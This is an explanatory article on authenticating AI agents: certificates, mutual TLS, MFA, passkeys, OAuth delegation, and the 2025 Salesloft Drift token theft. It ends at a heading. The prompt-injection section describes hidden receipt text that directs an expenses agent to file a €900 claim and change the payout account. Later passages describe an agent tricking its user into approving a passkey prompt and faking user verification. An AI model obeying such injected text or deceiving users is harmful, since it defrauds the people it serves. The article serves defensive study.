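# Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and certificate-based identity for AI agents

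## How people and software prove who they are

Authentication is how a person or a piece of software proves an identity to a computer system. Authorization determines what that person or software may then do. Most sign-in methods are designed for a person at a screen and don't fit AI agents as well. An AI agent is software in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Agents read mail, query databases and fill in forms on other people's systems, whose owners need to know which agent is connecting, who runs it and who authorized it.

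The means of answering are mostly older than the agents. The X.509 certificate format dates from 1988, and OAuth 2.0, a common way to give a program limited access to someone's account, from 2012. Credentials have changed less than the software that holds them. (A credential is anything a party presents or uses to prove an identity, such as a password, key, certificate or token.)

### Four questions about one claim

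Ana travels for work. She deploys an expenses agent that reads the receipts in her mail and files claims with an accounting service, which belongs to a different company. The agent runs on her employer's cloud account, so her employer is its operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it. A service here is the system that receives an agent's request and decides whether to accept it.

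Suppose the service receives a request in the expenses agent's name to reimburse Ana €84 for a train ticket. The service has to check who the agent is, who runs it, what it may do, and whether Ana wanted this action. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others. A different program may have sent the request. A stranger may be running an exact copy of the agent on a rented server. The agent and its operator may both be genuine, but Ana may have allowed the agent only to draft claims, not submit them. Even if the agent had permission to submit claims, Ana may not have wanted this one because she had already filed it by hand.

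South's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in, reduces most of this to one authorization question: may this agent do this thing, for this party, now? South says that answering it requires the agent software to authenticate as itself, and the user to authenticate and show that she means to delegate particular permissions. South also warns that an agent's actions often can't be distinguished from its user's. If Ana gives the agent her own password, the agent impersonates her and the service sees only Ana. Under delegation, the agent acts for her under its own identity, so the service can see both parties.

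Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program sends with its requests. If Ana's agent and a colleague's travel-booking agent send the same key, the service cannot tell from the key which agent is calling.

### Keys and signatures

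When someone logs in with a password, whoever runs the site receives the secret. Public-key cryptography lets an agent prove its identity without revealing a secret. The agent holds two mathematically related keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The agent uses the private key to sign a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature.

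A signature alone is not enough for signing in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out sign-in rules in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues. According to NIST's *Glossary*, a digital signature protects the authenticity and integrity of data but gives no protection against replay. Someone who records a signed message reading "I am the expenses agent" could send the same bytes again tomorrow. The remedy is a challenge-response protocol, in which the agent signs something new each time:

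1. The service generates a fresh value *c*, the challenge, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent computes *s* = Sign(private key, *c*) and returns *s*.
3. The service computes Verify(public key, *c*, *s*) and accepts the agent if the check succeeds.

Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the challenge must be at least 64 bits long and must either never repeat during the life of the key or come from an approved random generator. There are about 18 quintillion 64-bit values, so a random challenge is very unlikely to repeat, and a recorded answer to an earlier challenge is almost certainly useless. The private key never crosses the network.

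The exchange shows that whoever answered controls the private key. It leaves open whose key it is.

### Certificates and the chain behind them

A certificate fills that gap. It is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder, and the body or server that signs it is a certificate authority. Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, specify the format that most of the internet uses. A certificate for Ana's agent might hold the following:

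| Field | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Serial number | A number that this issuer gives to no other certificate |
| Issuer | The employer's certificate authority for cloud software |
| Validity | From 09:00 to 10:00 on 7 December 2026 |
| Subject, or alternative name | The expenses agent, under the employer's domain |
| Public key | The agent's public key and its algorithm |
| Extensions | Permitted uses of the key; a flag showing that the holder is not a certificate authority |
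| Signature | The issuer's signature over everything above |

A certificate contains no secrets, so anyone can have a copy, but they can't use it to impersonate the owner without the matching private key. Because the signature exposes any tampering, certificates can also be sent over untrusted networks and stored on untrusted servers.

The accounting service needs the issuer's public key to check the certificate, but it might hold only the key of the employer's top-level authority. That authority has certified the cloud authority, which has certified the agent. The top-level key is then the trust anchor, the fixed point from which checking starts. In the procedure Cooper and colleagues describe, the service works down from the anchor. For each certificate, it confirms that the signature verifies under the key it currently trusts, that the current time falls within the validity period, that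 the issuer has not revoked the certificate, and that the issuer's name is the expected one. The key inside that certificate then becomes the trusted key for the next step. Before using that key to check another certificate, the service also confirms that the key's holder is allowed to sign certificates. Without this check, Ana's agent could issue a valid-looking certificate to any program.

Extensions can add further restrictions to the chain. For example, the top-level authority can limit the cloud authority to names under the employer's domain, so that the cloud authority cannot certify an agent in another company's name. If an issuer marks an extension as critical, software that does not understand it must reject the certificate.

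Cooper and colleagues treat the choice of which anchors the service starts from as a matter of policy, which the checking procedure cannot settle. The anchor's key also has to reach the service by some trustworthy route outside that procedure. In Ana's case, somebody at the accounting company has to decide that her employer's authority is good enough to vouch for the employer's agents, and install that authority's key.

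An authority may need to revoke a certificate before it expires, because someone has stolen the private key or an employee has left. The classic method is a certificate revocation list, a signed and dated list of serial numbers that the authority publishes every hour, day or week. Until the next list comes out, services may go on accepting the revoked certificate. This delay matters more for agents than for people, because a stolen agent key that signs one request a second can get 3,600 requests accepted in an hour. Online status checks shorten the delay, but the service must trust the status server and be able to reach it. Very short validity periods, like the one hour in the table, also limit the damage.

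### Ordinary TLS and mutual TLS

Certificates are used mostly in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server proves its identity. Ana's browser checks the accounting site's certificate, but Ana doesn't prove who she is until she signs in. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current edition of the standard, requires server authentication but makes client authentication optional.

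Mutual TLS uses the option to authenticate the client as well as the server. During the handshake, the opening exchange that sets up the encryption, the server sends its certificate and proof that it holds the matching private key, as usual, but also requests a certificate from the client. The client replies with its certificate and a signature made with its private key. The signature covers earlier messages from the same handshake, which serve as the fresh challenge. This identifies each certificate holder to the other.

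Certificates in this arrangement can show who the agent is and, if the issuer's name identifies the employer, who runs it, but not what the agent may do. Rescorla leaves the interpretation of certificates to the designers of protocols that run on top of TLS. A service could find "expenses agent" in a valid certificate and still be unable to determine whether that agent may submit claims for Ana.

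### Factors, and how a false site gets around them

People usually sign in with authentication factors rather than certificates. NIST divides these factors into three types: something you know (a password), something you have (a phone or a security key) and something you are (a fingerprint). Multi-factor authentication, or MFA, requires at least two different types, so two passwords do not count. One device can supply both, as when a phone holds a private key and allows its use only after a fingerprint check. Because the types differ, a thief who gets one of Ana's factors, such as her phone or password, still needs another of a different type.

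MFA protects well against a thief working alone and badly against one who has Ana's unwitting help. In a phishing attack, the attacker lures her to a counterfeit site. Say she follows a link in a mail to a page that looks like the accounting service's sign-in form:

1. Ana types her password into the false site, and the attacker's software enters it at the real site within a second.
2. The real site accepts the password and texts a six-digit code to her phone.
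3. Ana types the code into the false site, which is showing the form she expects.
4. The attacker's software enters the code at the real site, and the attacker is signed in as Ana.

A code from an authenticator app can also be phished. The app and the real site share a secret, and each computes the code from that secret and the time. NIST requires a time-based code to change at least every two minutes and lets a site accept it only once. Those rules stop someone who finds an old code, but not an attacker who uses a fresh code before Ana can. NIST does not count any method with manual entry as phishing-resistant, because nothing connects a hand-typed code to the session in which its owner meant to use it.

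NIST defines phishing resistance as the ability of the authentication protocol to keep secrets and valid proofs from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the party signing in. The protocol must therefore protect Ana even when a false site fools her, whether she reached it through an email, a search result or her own typing error.

Meeting the definition requires a cryptographic key, and NIST recognises two methods. Verifier name binding ties the proof to the site's name. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys (sign-in key pairs that each work for one website), chooses the key according to the domain name that the connection has authenticated. There is no matching key for the false site, however convincing the page looks. Channel binding ties the proof to the connection. The signature covers values unique to one encrypted connection, so a proof that Ana's device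 makes for its connection to the false site fails when the attacker forwards it over a different connection to the real one. Mutual TLS and the smart cards that US federal staff carry both work this way.

NIST accepts both name binding and channel binding but ranks channel binding higher. Name binding relies on certificates being issued only to a domain's rightful owner. If an attacker obtains a wrongly issued certificate for the accounting service's real domain and diverts Ana's traffic, the name matches and name binding lets the relay through. Channel binding still stops the relay, because Ana's connection to the attacker is separate from the attacker's connection to the service.

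Phishing resistance and MFA are separate properties. A password with a texted code is multi-factor but easy to phish. A security key that needs only a touch, with no PIN or fingerprint check, is a single factor and can be phishing-resistant.

### How Ana gives the agent access

After signing in, Ana could give the agent her password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists four problems with this older practice. The program has to store the password, and it can do everything the user can. The user can revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. A break-in at any of those programs exposes the account. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a time-limited credential that lets the program call a service within stated permissions. OAuth 2.1 is still a working draft that combines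 the 2012 standard with later security fixes.

Four parties take part: Ana, her agent, the accounting service, and an authorization server, which issues access tokens after checking who asks and what is allowed. In the most common arrangement the exchange runs like this:

1. The agent directs Ana's browser to the authorization server with a request for a certain scope, meaning a set of permissions. Here the scope might be "create claims".
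2. Ana signs in at the authorization server and approves the request. Her browser returns to the agent with a temporary code.
3. The agent authenticates itself to the authorization server and presents the code.
4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token for the approved scope.
5. The agent sends the claim for €84 to the accounting service together with the token.
6. The service validates the token, confirms that the scope covers the request, and files the claim.

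Ana's password or passkey never reaches the agent, so she can sign in by a phishing-resistant method without any change to the agent's software. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a second credential that the agent can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The agent can then work for weeks without asking Ana to sign in again, until she or the server revokes the refresh token.

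OAuth mainly determines what the agent may do, and it does so in advance. The authorization server applies its policies when it creates the token, so the service later only needs to validate that token. Ana's approval on Monday therefore covers a claim on Thursday that she has never seen.

Tokens also differ in how easily a thief can use them. An attacker who copies a bearer token from a log file or a database can use it from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it, and a passkey doesn't help because the attacker never has to sign in. A sender-constrained token works only with a private key held by its rightful user, so a thief must also be able to use that key. The agent can prove it holds the key through mutual TLS, with the token bound to the agent's certificate. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines another method, which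 puts the proof in the application's own messages. Hardt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens but do not require them, so a service can follow their draft and still accept bearer tokens.

### Why "multi-factor" fits software badly

MFA usually adds little security when an agent authenticates to the authorization server. Ana's factors are independent because of facts about her body and her belongings, but an agent has no body and no separate device. Its password, the knowledge factor, is a string in storage, probably close to the private key that serves as its possession factor. Whoever breaks into the machine can usually copy both.

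"Something you are" applies to agents even less well. Otsuka and colleagues contrast the stable biological features behind human identity with an agent's model weights, instructions and credentials, all of which can change. The weights can also run in many places at once. A digital fingerprint of the agent's files would match the stranger's copy on the rented server as well as the original.

Another, smaller gap concerns authentication intent. NIST wants some sign-ins to show that the user meant to authenticate, for example by pressing a button on a security key, so that malicious software cannot use the key without its owner's knowledge. If an agent triggers the button itself, the press is not evidence of anyone's intent.

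The nearest equivalent to MFA for an agent is evidence from several sources that a single break-in is unlikely to compromise all at once. The agent can sign a challenge with its key, ideally one kept in hardware that prevents software from copying it. NIST requires such hardware for people at AAL3, its strictest assurance level. The platform can supply attestation, which is evidence about what software is running and where. It treats the agent as a workload, a running piece of software with its own identity, and systems such as SPIFFE issue certificates on that basis. The operator can confirm that it registered the agent and is still responsible for it. The stranger's copy of the expenses agent would run on the wrong platform and have no operator to vouch for it, even if the stranger had obtained the key.

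How independent these sources are depends on the set-up. If one administrator account at Ana's employer controls the cloud platform, the key storage and the certificate authority, an attacker who takes over that account can produce all three kinds of evidence. The three checks then protect no better than one against that attacker, and counting credentials would not reveal the weakness.

The term "phishing-resistant" applies to software much more easily, because it describes the protocol rather than a body or device. If an agent connects to an impostor over mutual TLS, the impostor gets a signature it can't use anywhere else. But an agent that logs in by typing Ana's password into a web form can be tricked by a fake site, just as she can.

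### Prompt injection

Whether Ana wanted the action is still the hardest of the four questions, mainly because of prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker makes an agent follow instructions by placing them in material the agent reads. The expenses agent reads Ana's mail, and anyone can send her mail. An attacker could send a hotel receipt containing instructions in white lettering to file a further claim for €900 and change the account for reimbursements. Ana would not see the instructions, but the agent's model would read them with the rest of the receipt and might act on them.

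The request that then reaches the accounting service comes from the right agent, under the right operator, with a valid token. A sender-constrained token makes no difference, because the agent itself holds the key and signs the request. Mutual TLS protects the claim in transit but does not check whether it is true. More generally, Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. They attribute this limit to the models, which can produce different outputs from the same input, so it holds even when nobody is attacking.

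The token's scope still matters. If Ana approved only the creation of claims, the service will refuse to change the account, and the €900 will go to Ana if anyone approves it.

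## Passkey sign-in for the people who deploy agents

An agent's authority usually begins with a person's sign-in. Ana's expenses agent gets its first access token only after Ana signs in to the authorization server and approves the request. An attacker who can sign in as Ana can approve a different agent, and that agent's token will be just as valid.

Passkeys make this sign-in much harder to steal. They follow WebAuthn, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the first public draft of the standard's fourth version, sets out the full procedure. It involves the site's server, the browser, and the authenticator, which is the device or software that holds the private key. Suppose Ana's authenticator is her phone, and the accounting service runs its sign-in page and authorization server at ledger.example.

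### Registering a passkey

Ana first signs in by whatever method she already uses. Then:

1. The server sends her browser a random challenge, an identifier for her account and a list of signature algorithms that it accepts. The request also names a site identifier, here "ledger.example".
2. The browser compares the site identifier with the domain of the page that made the request. They must match, or the identifier must be a parent of the page's domain, so a page at login.ledger.example may use it too. Otherwise the browser normally stops with an error.
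3. The phone asks Ana for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN and generates a new key pair for this site and account.
4. The phone returns the public key and a credential ID, which is a label for the key pair. It can add an attestation statement, which here means signed evidence of the authenticator's make and model. The browser adds a record of the challenge and of the page's origin, for example https://ledger.example.
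5. The server checks the challenge, the origin and the site identifier, confirms that no account already uses this credential ID, and stores the public key with Ana's account.

The credential ID check stops an attacker who has learned Ana's credential ID and public key from registering them under his own account. If the server let his registration replace hers, Ana's next sign-in could put her in his account, where he could read any receipts she uploaded.

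Registration is also when an attacker can do the most lasting damage. W3C acknowledges that an attestation statement can't show that the new key came from the authenticator Ana meant to use. Malicious code in the site's own page could replace Ana's public key with the attacker's. The attacker would then have to tamper with every later sign-in too, because Ana's real key would fail against the stored one, which might expose the attack.

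### Signing in

Sign-in is the challenge-response exchange with the site's name built in:

1. The server sends a fresh random challenge. W3C recommends at least 16 bytes, twice NIST's minimum.
2. The browser checks the site identifier against the page's domain again. It then writes the client data, *C*, which records the type of operation, the challenge and the page's origin. The browser fills in the origin itself, so the page cannot supply a false one.
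3. The phone looks for a key that belongs to this site identifier and asks Ana to unlock it.
4. The phone puts together the authenticator data, *A*, which contains a hash of the site identifier, a counter and several yes-or-no flags. It computes *s* = Sign(private key, *A* ‖ SHA-256(*C*)), where ‖ means joining the two strings and SHA-256 is a standard hash function.
5. The server finds Ana's stored public key and checks the operation type, challenge, origin, site identifier, flags and signature. If any check fails, it refuses the sign-in.

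Two of the flags record what Ana did. "User present" means somebody touched or otherwise operated the authenticator, and the server must always require it. "User verified" means the authenticator also checked a fingerprint, face or PIN. The default setting only prefers verification, so someone using a security key without a PIN or fingerprint reader can still sign in with only a touch. To get two factors from the passkey itself, a service has to set verification to "required" and check the "user verified" flag.

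If the counter hasn't risen since the last sign-in, two copies of the key may be in use, although a malfunction or signatures arriving out of order could also cause this. Some authenticators leave the counter at zero, and the server then skips the comparison.

### What Level 3 adds

Level 3 of the standard became a W3C Recommendation, or finished standard, on 25 August 2026, replacing Level 2 from April 2021. *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, an article in the trade outlet PPC Land, describes Level 3 as mostly making official what browsers already did. Safari, for instance, had shipped several of the new features in September 2024.

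For people who deploy agents, the most useful addition is probably a pair of backup flags. The first records whether a passkey can be copied off the device that created it, and it never changes. The second records whether the passkey is currently backed up. Ana's employer could use the first flag to refuse copyable passkeys for administrators who can register agents.

Level 3 also lets one passkey work across related domains. The accounting service could publish a list at ledger.example that includes its British and Singaporean sites. Browsers that support the feature must handle at least five distinct names on such a list. Each added domain lets more pages request Ana's signature. If the company let a listed domain lapse and an attacker bought it, Ana's browser would accept the attacker's page, and only the server's own origin check could still block the sign-in.

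Two smaller changes affect how sites create and remove passkeys. A site can now create one without a prominent prompt, typically just after a password sign-in, if the user has already consented. That should move many people off passwords, but the browser may skip the presence and verification checks during creation. A site can also signal to an authenticator that a passkey is no longer valid, so that it stops appearing in Ana's list, but the site gets no confirmation that this worked. To be sure a passkey is withdrawn, the service deletes the public key from its own records, after which the private key can no longer be used to sign in there.

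### One relay attack, tried twice

An attacker hosts the relay described earlier at ledger-login.example and emails Ana a link to it, with a message saying that her train claim needs correcting. Ana believes the page is real both times.

| Stage | Ana uses a password and an app code | Ana uses a passkey |
|---|---|---|
| The real site asks the attacker for proof | It wants the password and a six-digit code | It wants a signature over a fresh challenge |
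| The false page passes the request to Ana | It shows two boxes to fill in | It asks her browser for a signature for ledger.example |
| Ana cooperates | She types both | She clicks "Sign in" |
| Her browser responds | It sends what she typed to the page she is on | It compares ledger.example with ledger-login.example and stops with an error |
| The attacker forwards the result | The password and code reach the real site within seconds | There is nothing to forward |
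| Outcome | The attacker is signed in as Ana | The attacker is still at the sign-in page |

The browser stops the attack by comparing the site identifier with the page's domain and rejecting the sign-in when they don't match. It does this before the phone receives any request, so Ana can't approve one by mistake. If the browser supports related domains, it first fetches the list from ledger.example, doesn't find the false site there, and rejects the sign-in.

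The attacker could instead request a passkey for ledger-login.example. The browser allows that, but Ana has no such passkey. If the attacker persuades her to create one, the real site will reject its signatures because it has no record of the passkey's public key.

Finally, suppose faulty software skips the comparison and the phone signs anyway. The client data still records the origin https://ledger-login.example, so the real server rejects it. If the attacker edits the origin before forwarding the data, the hash changes and the signature no longer verifies. W3C requires servers to check the origin partly to guard against such faults. These checks don't protect against malware that controls the browser, because the browser records the origin and the malware can make it record a false one.

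### Who can copy the key

A synced passkey's private key is copied between a user's devices through a provider such as Apple, Google or a password manager, while a device-bound passkey's private key stays on one phone, laptop or security key. Many employers and governments also use smart cards, which hold a private key and its X.509 certificate.

| | Synced passkey | Device-bound passkey | Smart card with certificate |
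|---|---|---|---|
| Where the private key is | On each of Ana's devices, with an encrypted copy at the provider | In one device | In the card's chip |
| Who can copy it | Ana, and anyone who takes over her sync account and passes its checks | Nobody, if the hardware works as intended | Nobody, if the chip works as intended |
| After a loss | Ana restores it on a new device through the provider | She uses another registered passkey or goes through account recovery | The employer checks who she is and issues a new card |
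| How it is withdrawn | Each service deletes the public key | Each service deletes the public key | The issuer revokes the certificate |

Synced passkeys are as phishing-resistant as device-bound ones, since the browser checks the site's domain the same way for both. But an attacker who takes over Ana's sync account may get every passkey stored in it, and a sign-in to the accounting service with her passkey would look normal. NIST therefore doesn't allow synced passkeys at AAL3, its strictest assurance level.

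Several password managers let users share synced passkeys, so a sign-in with Ana's passkey isn't always proof that only Ana has it. People can share a device-bound passkey only by passing the device around. PPC Land says that a Google rule on passkeys forced advertising agencies to give up shared logins because a passkey can't be shared, but that reason applies only to device-bound passkeys.

A user who loses a device also loses any passkeys bound to it. W3C defines no way to back up a private key and instead advises sites to let users register several passkeys. Ana might keep one on her laptop and another on a security key in a drawer. In W3C's workplace example, the employer mails a security key with a passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN by another route, so someone who steals the envelope can't sign in.

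Smart cards give the employer central control over sign-in. Each card holds a certificate that names its owner, so any service that trusts the employer's certificate authority can accept Ana's card without a separate registration. A passkey doesn't say who she is, so each service has to store the public key that goes with her account. When Ana leaves the company, the employer can revoke her certificate once, and every service that checks certificate status will reject it, though possibly after a delay in publishing revocation lists. Her passkeys at outside services may keep working until someone removes them. Smart cards require a certificate authority, card readers or suitable phones, and staff to issue the cards, which is why they are common in government and rare on consumer websites.

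### How much protection this gives in practice

Good measurements of phishing-resistant sign-in are scarce. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft compared business accounts with and without MFA, using accounts in the company's cloud directory that had shown suspicious activity. MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% where the password had already leaked. For every 1,000 takeovers that would otherwise follow a leaked password, about 14 would still happen. However, Microsoft was studying its own product, and organisations that turn on MFA may be more careful in other ways. The figures also combine different kinds of MFA, including texted codes.

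In a Google study, Thomas and Moscicki (2019) compared how well sign-in methods protected Google accounts over a year of attacks. Texted codes blocked all the automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Prompts on the user's phone blocked 90% of targeted attacks. Nobody who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. That result fits the way the protocol works, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many of these users the attackers seriously tried to deceive.

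Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) claims that phishing-resistant MFA blocks more than 99% of identity attacks. It also reports that more than 97% of identity attacks are password attacks, most of them mass guessing. Any decent second factor, including a texted code, defeats mass guessing, so the 99% figure is little evidence of how well passkeys stop the relay attack they were designed to stop.

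None of these figures comes from a recent comparison of passkey users with similar people who use codes. The argument that passkeys resist phishing rests mainly on how the protocol works. It is a strong argument, but it covers only the sign-in step, which attackers can avoid in several ways.

### Ways round a passkey

Account recovery is the oldest way around passkey sign-in. An attacker phones the help desk, claims to be Ana, says she has lost her phone, and asks for a new passkey. If the clerk accepts an employee number and a date of birth as proof of identity, anyone who knows both can take over Ana's account.

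Fallback methods make the first version of the relay attack possible again. The false page displays a message that passkeys are temporarily unavailable, the attacker's software picks "Try another way" at the real site, and Ana types her password and app code. Adding passkeys while keeping the old methods makes sign-in more convenient but not much harder to phish. Some sites also reveal which accounts have no passkey. W3C warns that a server may ask for a passkey when given one username and a password when given another.

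An attacker can also exploit a consent screen without building a false site. The attacker registers an app called Expenses Helper with the authorization server and sends Ana the real link for approving it. Her passkey works because she is at ledger.example, and she grants the app permission to read and create claims. The attacker's software then receives a genuine token. People who try out many agents see a lot of these screens, so they can easily approve another without reading it closely. An employer can reduce the risk by letting staff approve only apps that an administrator has vetted.

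A similar trick abuses a sign-in method for televisions and other devices without a convenient keyboard. The device shows a short code, which its owner enters on a phone before signing in there. An attacker can start this process on his own computer and send Ana the code, perhaps disguised as part of a meeting invitation. If she enters it at the real site and signs in with her passkey, the tokens go to the attacker's computer. In February 2025 Microsoft described such a campaign by a group it calls Storm-2372. Command-line tools also use this sign-in method, so an organisation that deploys agents from the command line may be reluctant to switch it off.

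Signing in on a laptop with a phone's passkey avoids this problem because the two devices must be within Bluetooth range of each other, while the television code can come from anywhere.

The last route starts after Ana signs in. The server gives her browser a session cookie, which the browser sends with each request so that she doesn't have to use her passkey on every page. An ordinary session cookie works for anyone who holds it, like a bearer token. Malware on Ana's laptop can copy the cookie, and the attacker can then load it into another browser and act as Ana until the session ends.

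### Tying the session to a device

Device Bound Session Credentials, a browser mechanism that Google proposed in 2024, shortens the useful life of a stolen cookie:

1. After Ana signs in, the server asks her browser to set up a key for the session.
2. The browser creates a key pair, preferably in the laptop's security chip, and sends the public key with a signature over a challenge.
3. The server links the session to that key and sets a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
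4. When the cookie expires, the browser signs a new challenge and receives another.

A thief who copies the cookie has a few minutes to use it and can't renew it without the private key. Malware that stays on the laptop can keep collecting fresh cookies or act through Ana's browser directly. But the attacker then has to keep control of her laptop, which is riskier for them than copying a cookie once.

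The mechanism doesn't replace phishing-resistant sign-in. In the successful relay attack, the session begins in the attacker's browser, so the attacker's computer creates the key and the server binds the session to that computer. It also doesn't protect the expenses agent's tokens. The agent runs in the employer's cloud and doesn't use Ana's session cookie, so its access and refresh tokens need their own sender constraints.

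### When an agent asks for approval

Once the agent is running, its requests for permission are the most likely interruption to Ana's day. If it asks before reading each message, opening each receipt and filing each claim, she gets ninety prompts for thirty receipts. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, compares this to MFA fatigue, an attack in which someone who already has a user's password sends sign-in prompts to the user's phone until the user taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often trains its user to approve prompts for the same reason, even without an attacker. The log will then record that Ana approved every request, although she may have read almost none of them.

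A passkey prompt is harder to abuse in the original way because a remote attacker normally can't make it appear on Ana's phone, but an agent that operates her browser can. The phone then receives the request from the right place, and Ana can approve it with a fingerprint, which takes hardly more thought than a click.

NIST also warns about agents that ask the user for too much. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a way to ask the user for more information during a task. A badly built or hijacked agent could use it to ask for Ana's password. The protocol's documentation says not to use the feature for sensitive information, but a passkey protects Ana better because she has no secret to type in.

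One remedy NIST mentions is an approved "flight plan", in which the user agrees to a course of action once, in advance. Ana might allow the agent to file claims for November receipts, up to €200 each and €1,500 in total, with payment to her existing account. These limits need to be in the access token or somewhere else the service checks. If they are only in the agent's instructions, text in a malicious receipt may cause the model to ignore them. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, allow this level of detail, whereas an ordinary scope might specify only "create claims".

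Fresh passkey checks make sense for the few actions that would widen the agent's powers or outlast the current task. Google Ads does roughly this. According to PPC Land, it has required a passkey since 15 July 2026 for changes to linked accounts and user access, and since 5 August for issuing new OAuth refresh tokens through its API. The accounting service could likewise require a check for a new bank account for reimbursements, a higher claim limit, a new refresh token for an agent or any change to Ana's recovery details, but not for an €84 train ticket within the agreed limits. Adding another passkey should also require a check, because an attacker with a stolen session could otherwise register one and keep access after the session ends.

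A successful check is good evidence that someone unlocked Ana's authenticator within the last few minutes for a page on the real site, but the strength of that evidence depends on the authenticator. The W3C standard allows authenticators made entirely of software, and it includes a virtual one for automated testing in which a single setting makes every user check succeed. An agent that controls such an authenticator could set "user verified" without any user involved. A service can use attestation to require particular hardware, but many synced passkeys come without it.

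The check is weaker evidence of what Ana meant to approve. Her phone typically shows the site's name but not the new bank account number, and the signature covers a random challenge rather than the text of the change. The service can store each challenge with one pending change and apply only that change when the signature arrives. This stops an attacker from using Ana's approval for a different change, but the page may still have misled her about what she was approving. With the doctored hotel receipt, an agent working in her browser could request the account change and tell her that it needs her fingerprint to finish November's expenses.

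Work on signing the content itself has started. On his blog, self issued, the former WebAuthn editor Michael Jones points to a proposed extension that would sign arbitrary data with a separate key associated with the passkey. Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, lists phishing-resistant approval of agents' actions among the group's aims. In the meantime, the accounting service can send the new account number to an app on Ana's phone, outside the browser that the agent controls, and ask for the passkey there.

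## The theft of Salesloft Drift's access tokens in 2025

In August 2025, attackers copied data from many companies' accounts on Salesforce, a service where businesses keep customer records, without signing in as an employee. They used OAuth tokens that the companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Drift needs access to those records because it talks to visitors on a company's website and passes likely buyers to the sales staff. The attackers took the tokens that Salesloft stored for Drift, and the published accounts don't describe any manipulation of the chatbot's model.

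### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate, and published the findings in its *Trust Center*. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They also used GitHub personal access tokens, which work without a fresh sign-in, to look for secrets, and stole secrets stored as environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts). Then they got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and obtained the customers' tokens.

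*The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security company SpecterOps, says the attackers got from GitHub to AWS by using deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. Anyone who controlled the GitHub account could use those secrets to reach the cloud servers. Systems such as SPIFFE aim to replace stored keys like these with short-lived certificates.

The main dates after that come from Salesloft, from one of the victims, and from Google's report on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

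| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The attackers start taking data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Last confirmed day of data theft |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare, a victim |
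| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of tokens for Drift's email integration |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back, at first without some of its links to other services |

Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, published a minute-by-minute reconstruction of the attack. At 22:14 on 12 August the attackers used the stolen Drift credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and listed the kinds of record it contained. Over the next two days they counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how support staff handled cases, and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August they returned from a different address and exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare pieced the attack together from the remaining logs.

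Larsen and colleagues think the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. Customers paste passwords and keys into support tickets when something isn't working, and the attackers searched the stolen text for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Cloudflare searched the stolen cases itself, using pattern matching and a test for random-looking strings, and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Zscaler, a security company, lost customers' names, business email addresses, phone numbers and licensing details, along with the text of some support cases.

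### How many companies, and what remains unknown

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations were "potentially impacted", which is the figure usually given. Some of them lost nothing. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* includes the sign-in company Okta among the 700, although the attackers failed to get into its Salesforce account. By the time that article appeared, nearly 40 companies had publicly said that the campaign had reached them. Okta later went further than Google, writing in *First Drift, now Gainsight* that the attackers had compromised the applications of 700 or more entities.

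The attackers also stole a wider range of tokens than Salesloft first believed. On 20 August, Salesloft told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. Eight days later, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift as potentially compromised. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the attackers had tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Elastic, a search-software company, found its Salesforce data untouched but one mailbox exposed through Drift's email integration.

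Salesloft has never explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. CyberScoop pointed this out in September 2025, and Mandiant's closing summary later that month mentions the GitHub tokens but not how the attackers obtained them. Salesloft also hasn't described how the customers' tokens were stored in AWS or when the attackers copied them. These omissions make some of the controls below harder to judge.

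### Why the customers' MFA did not help

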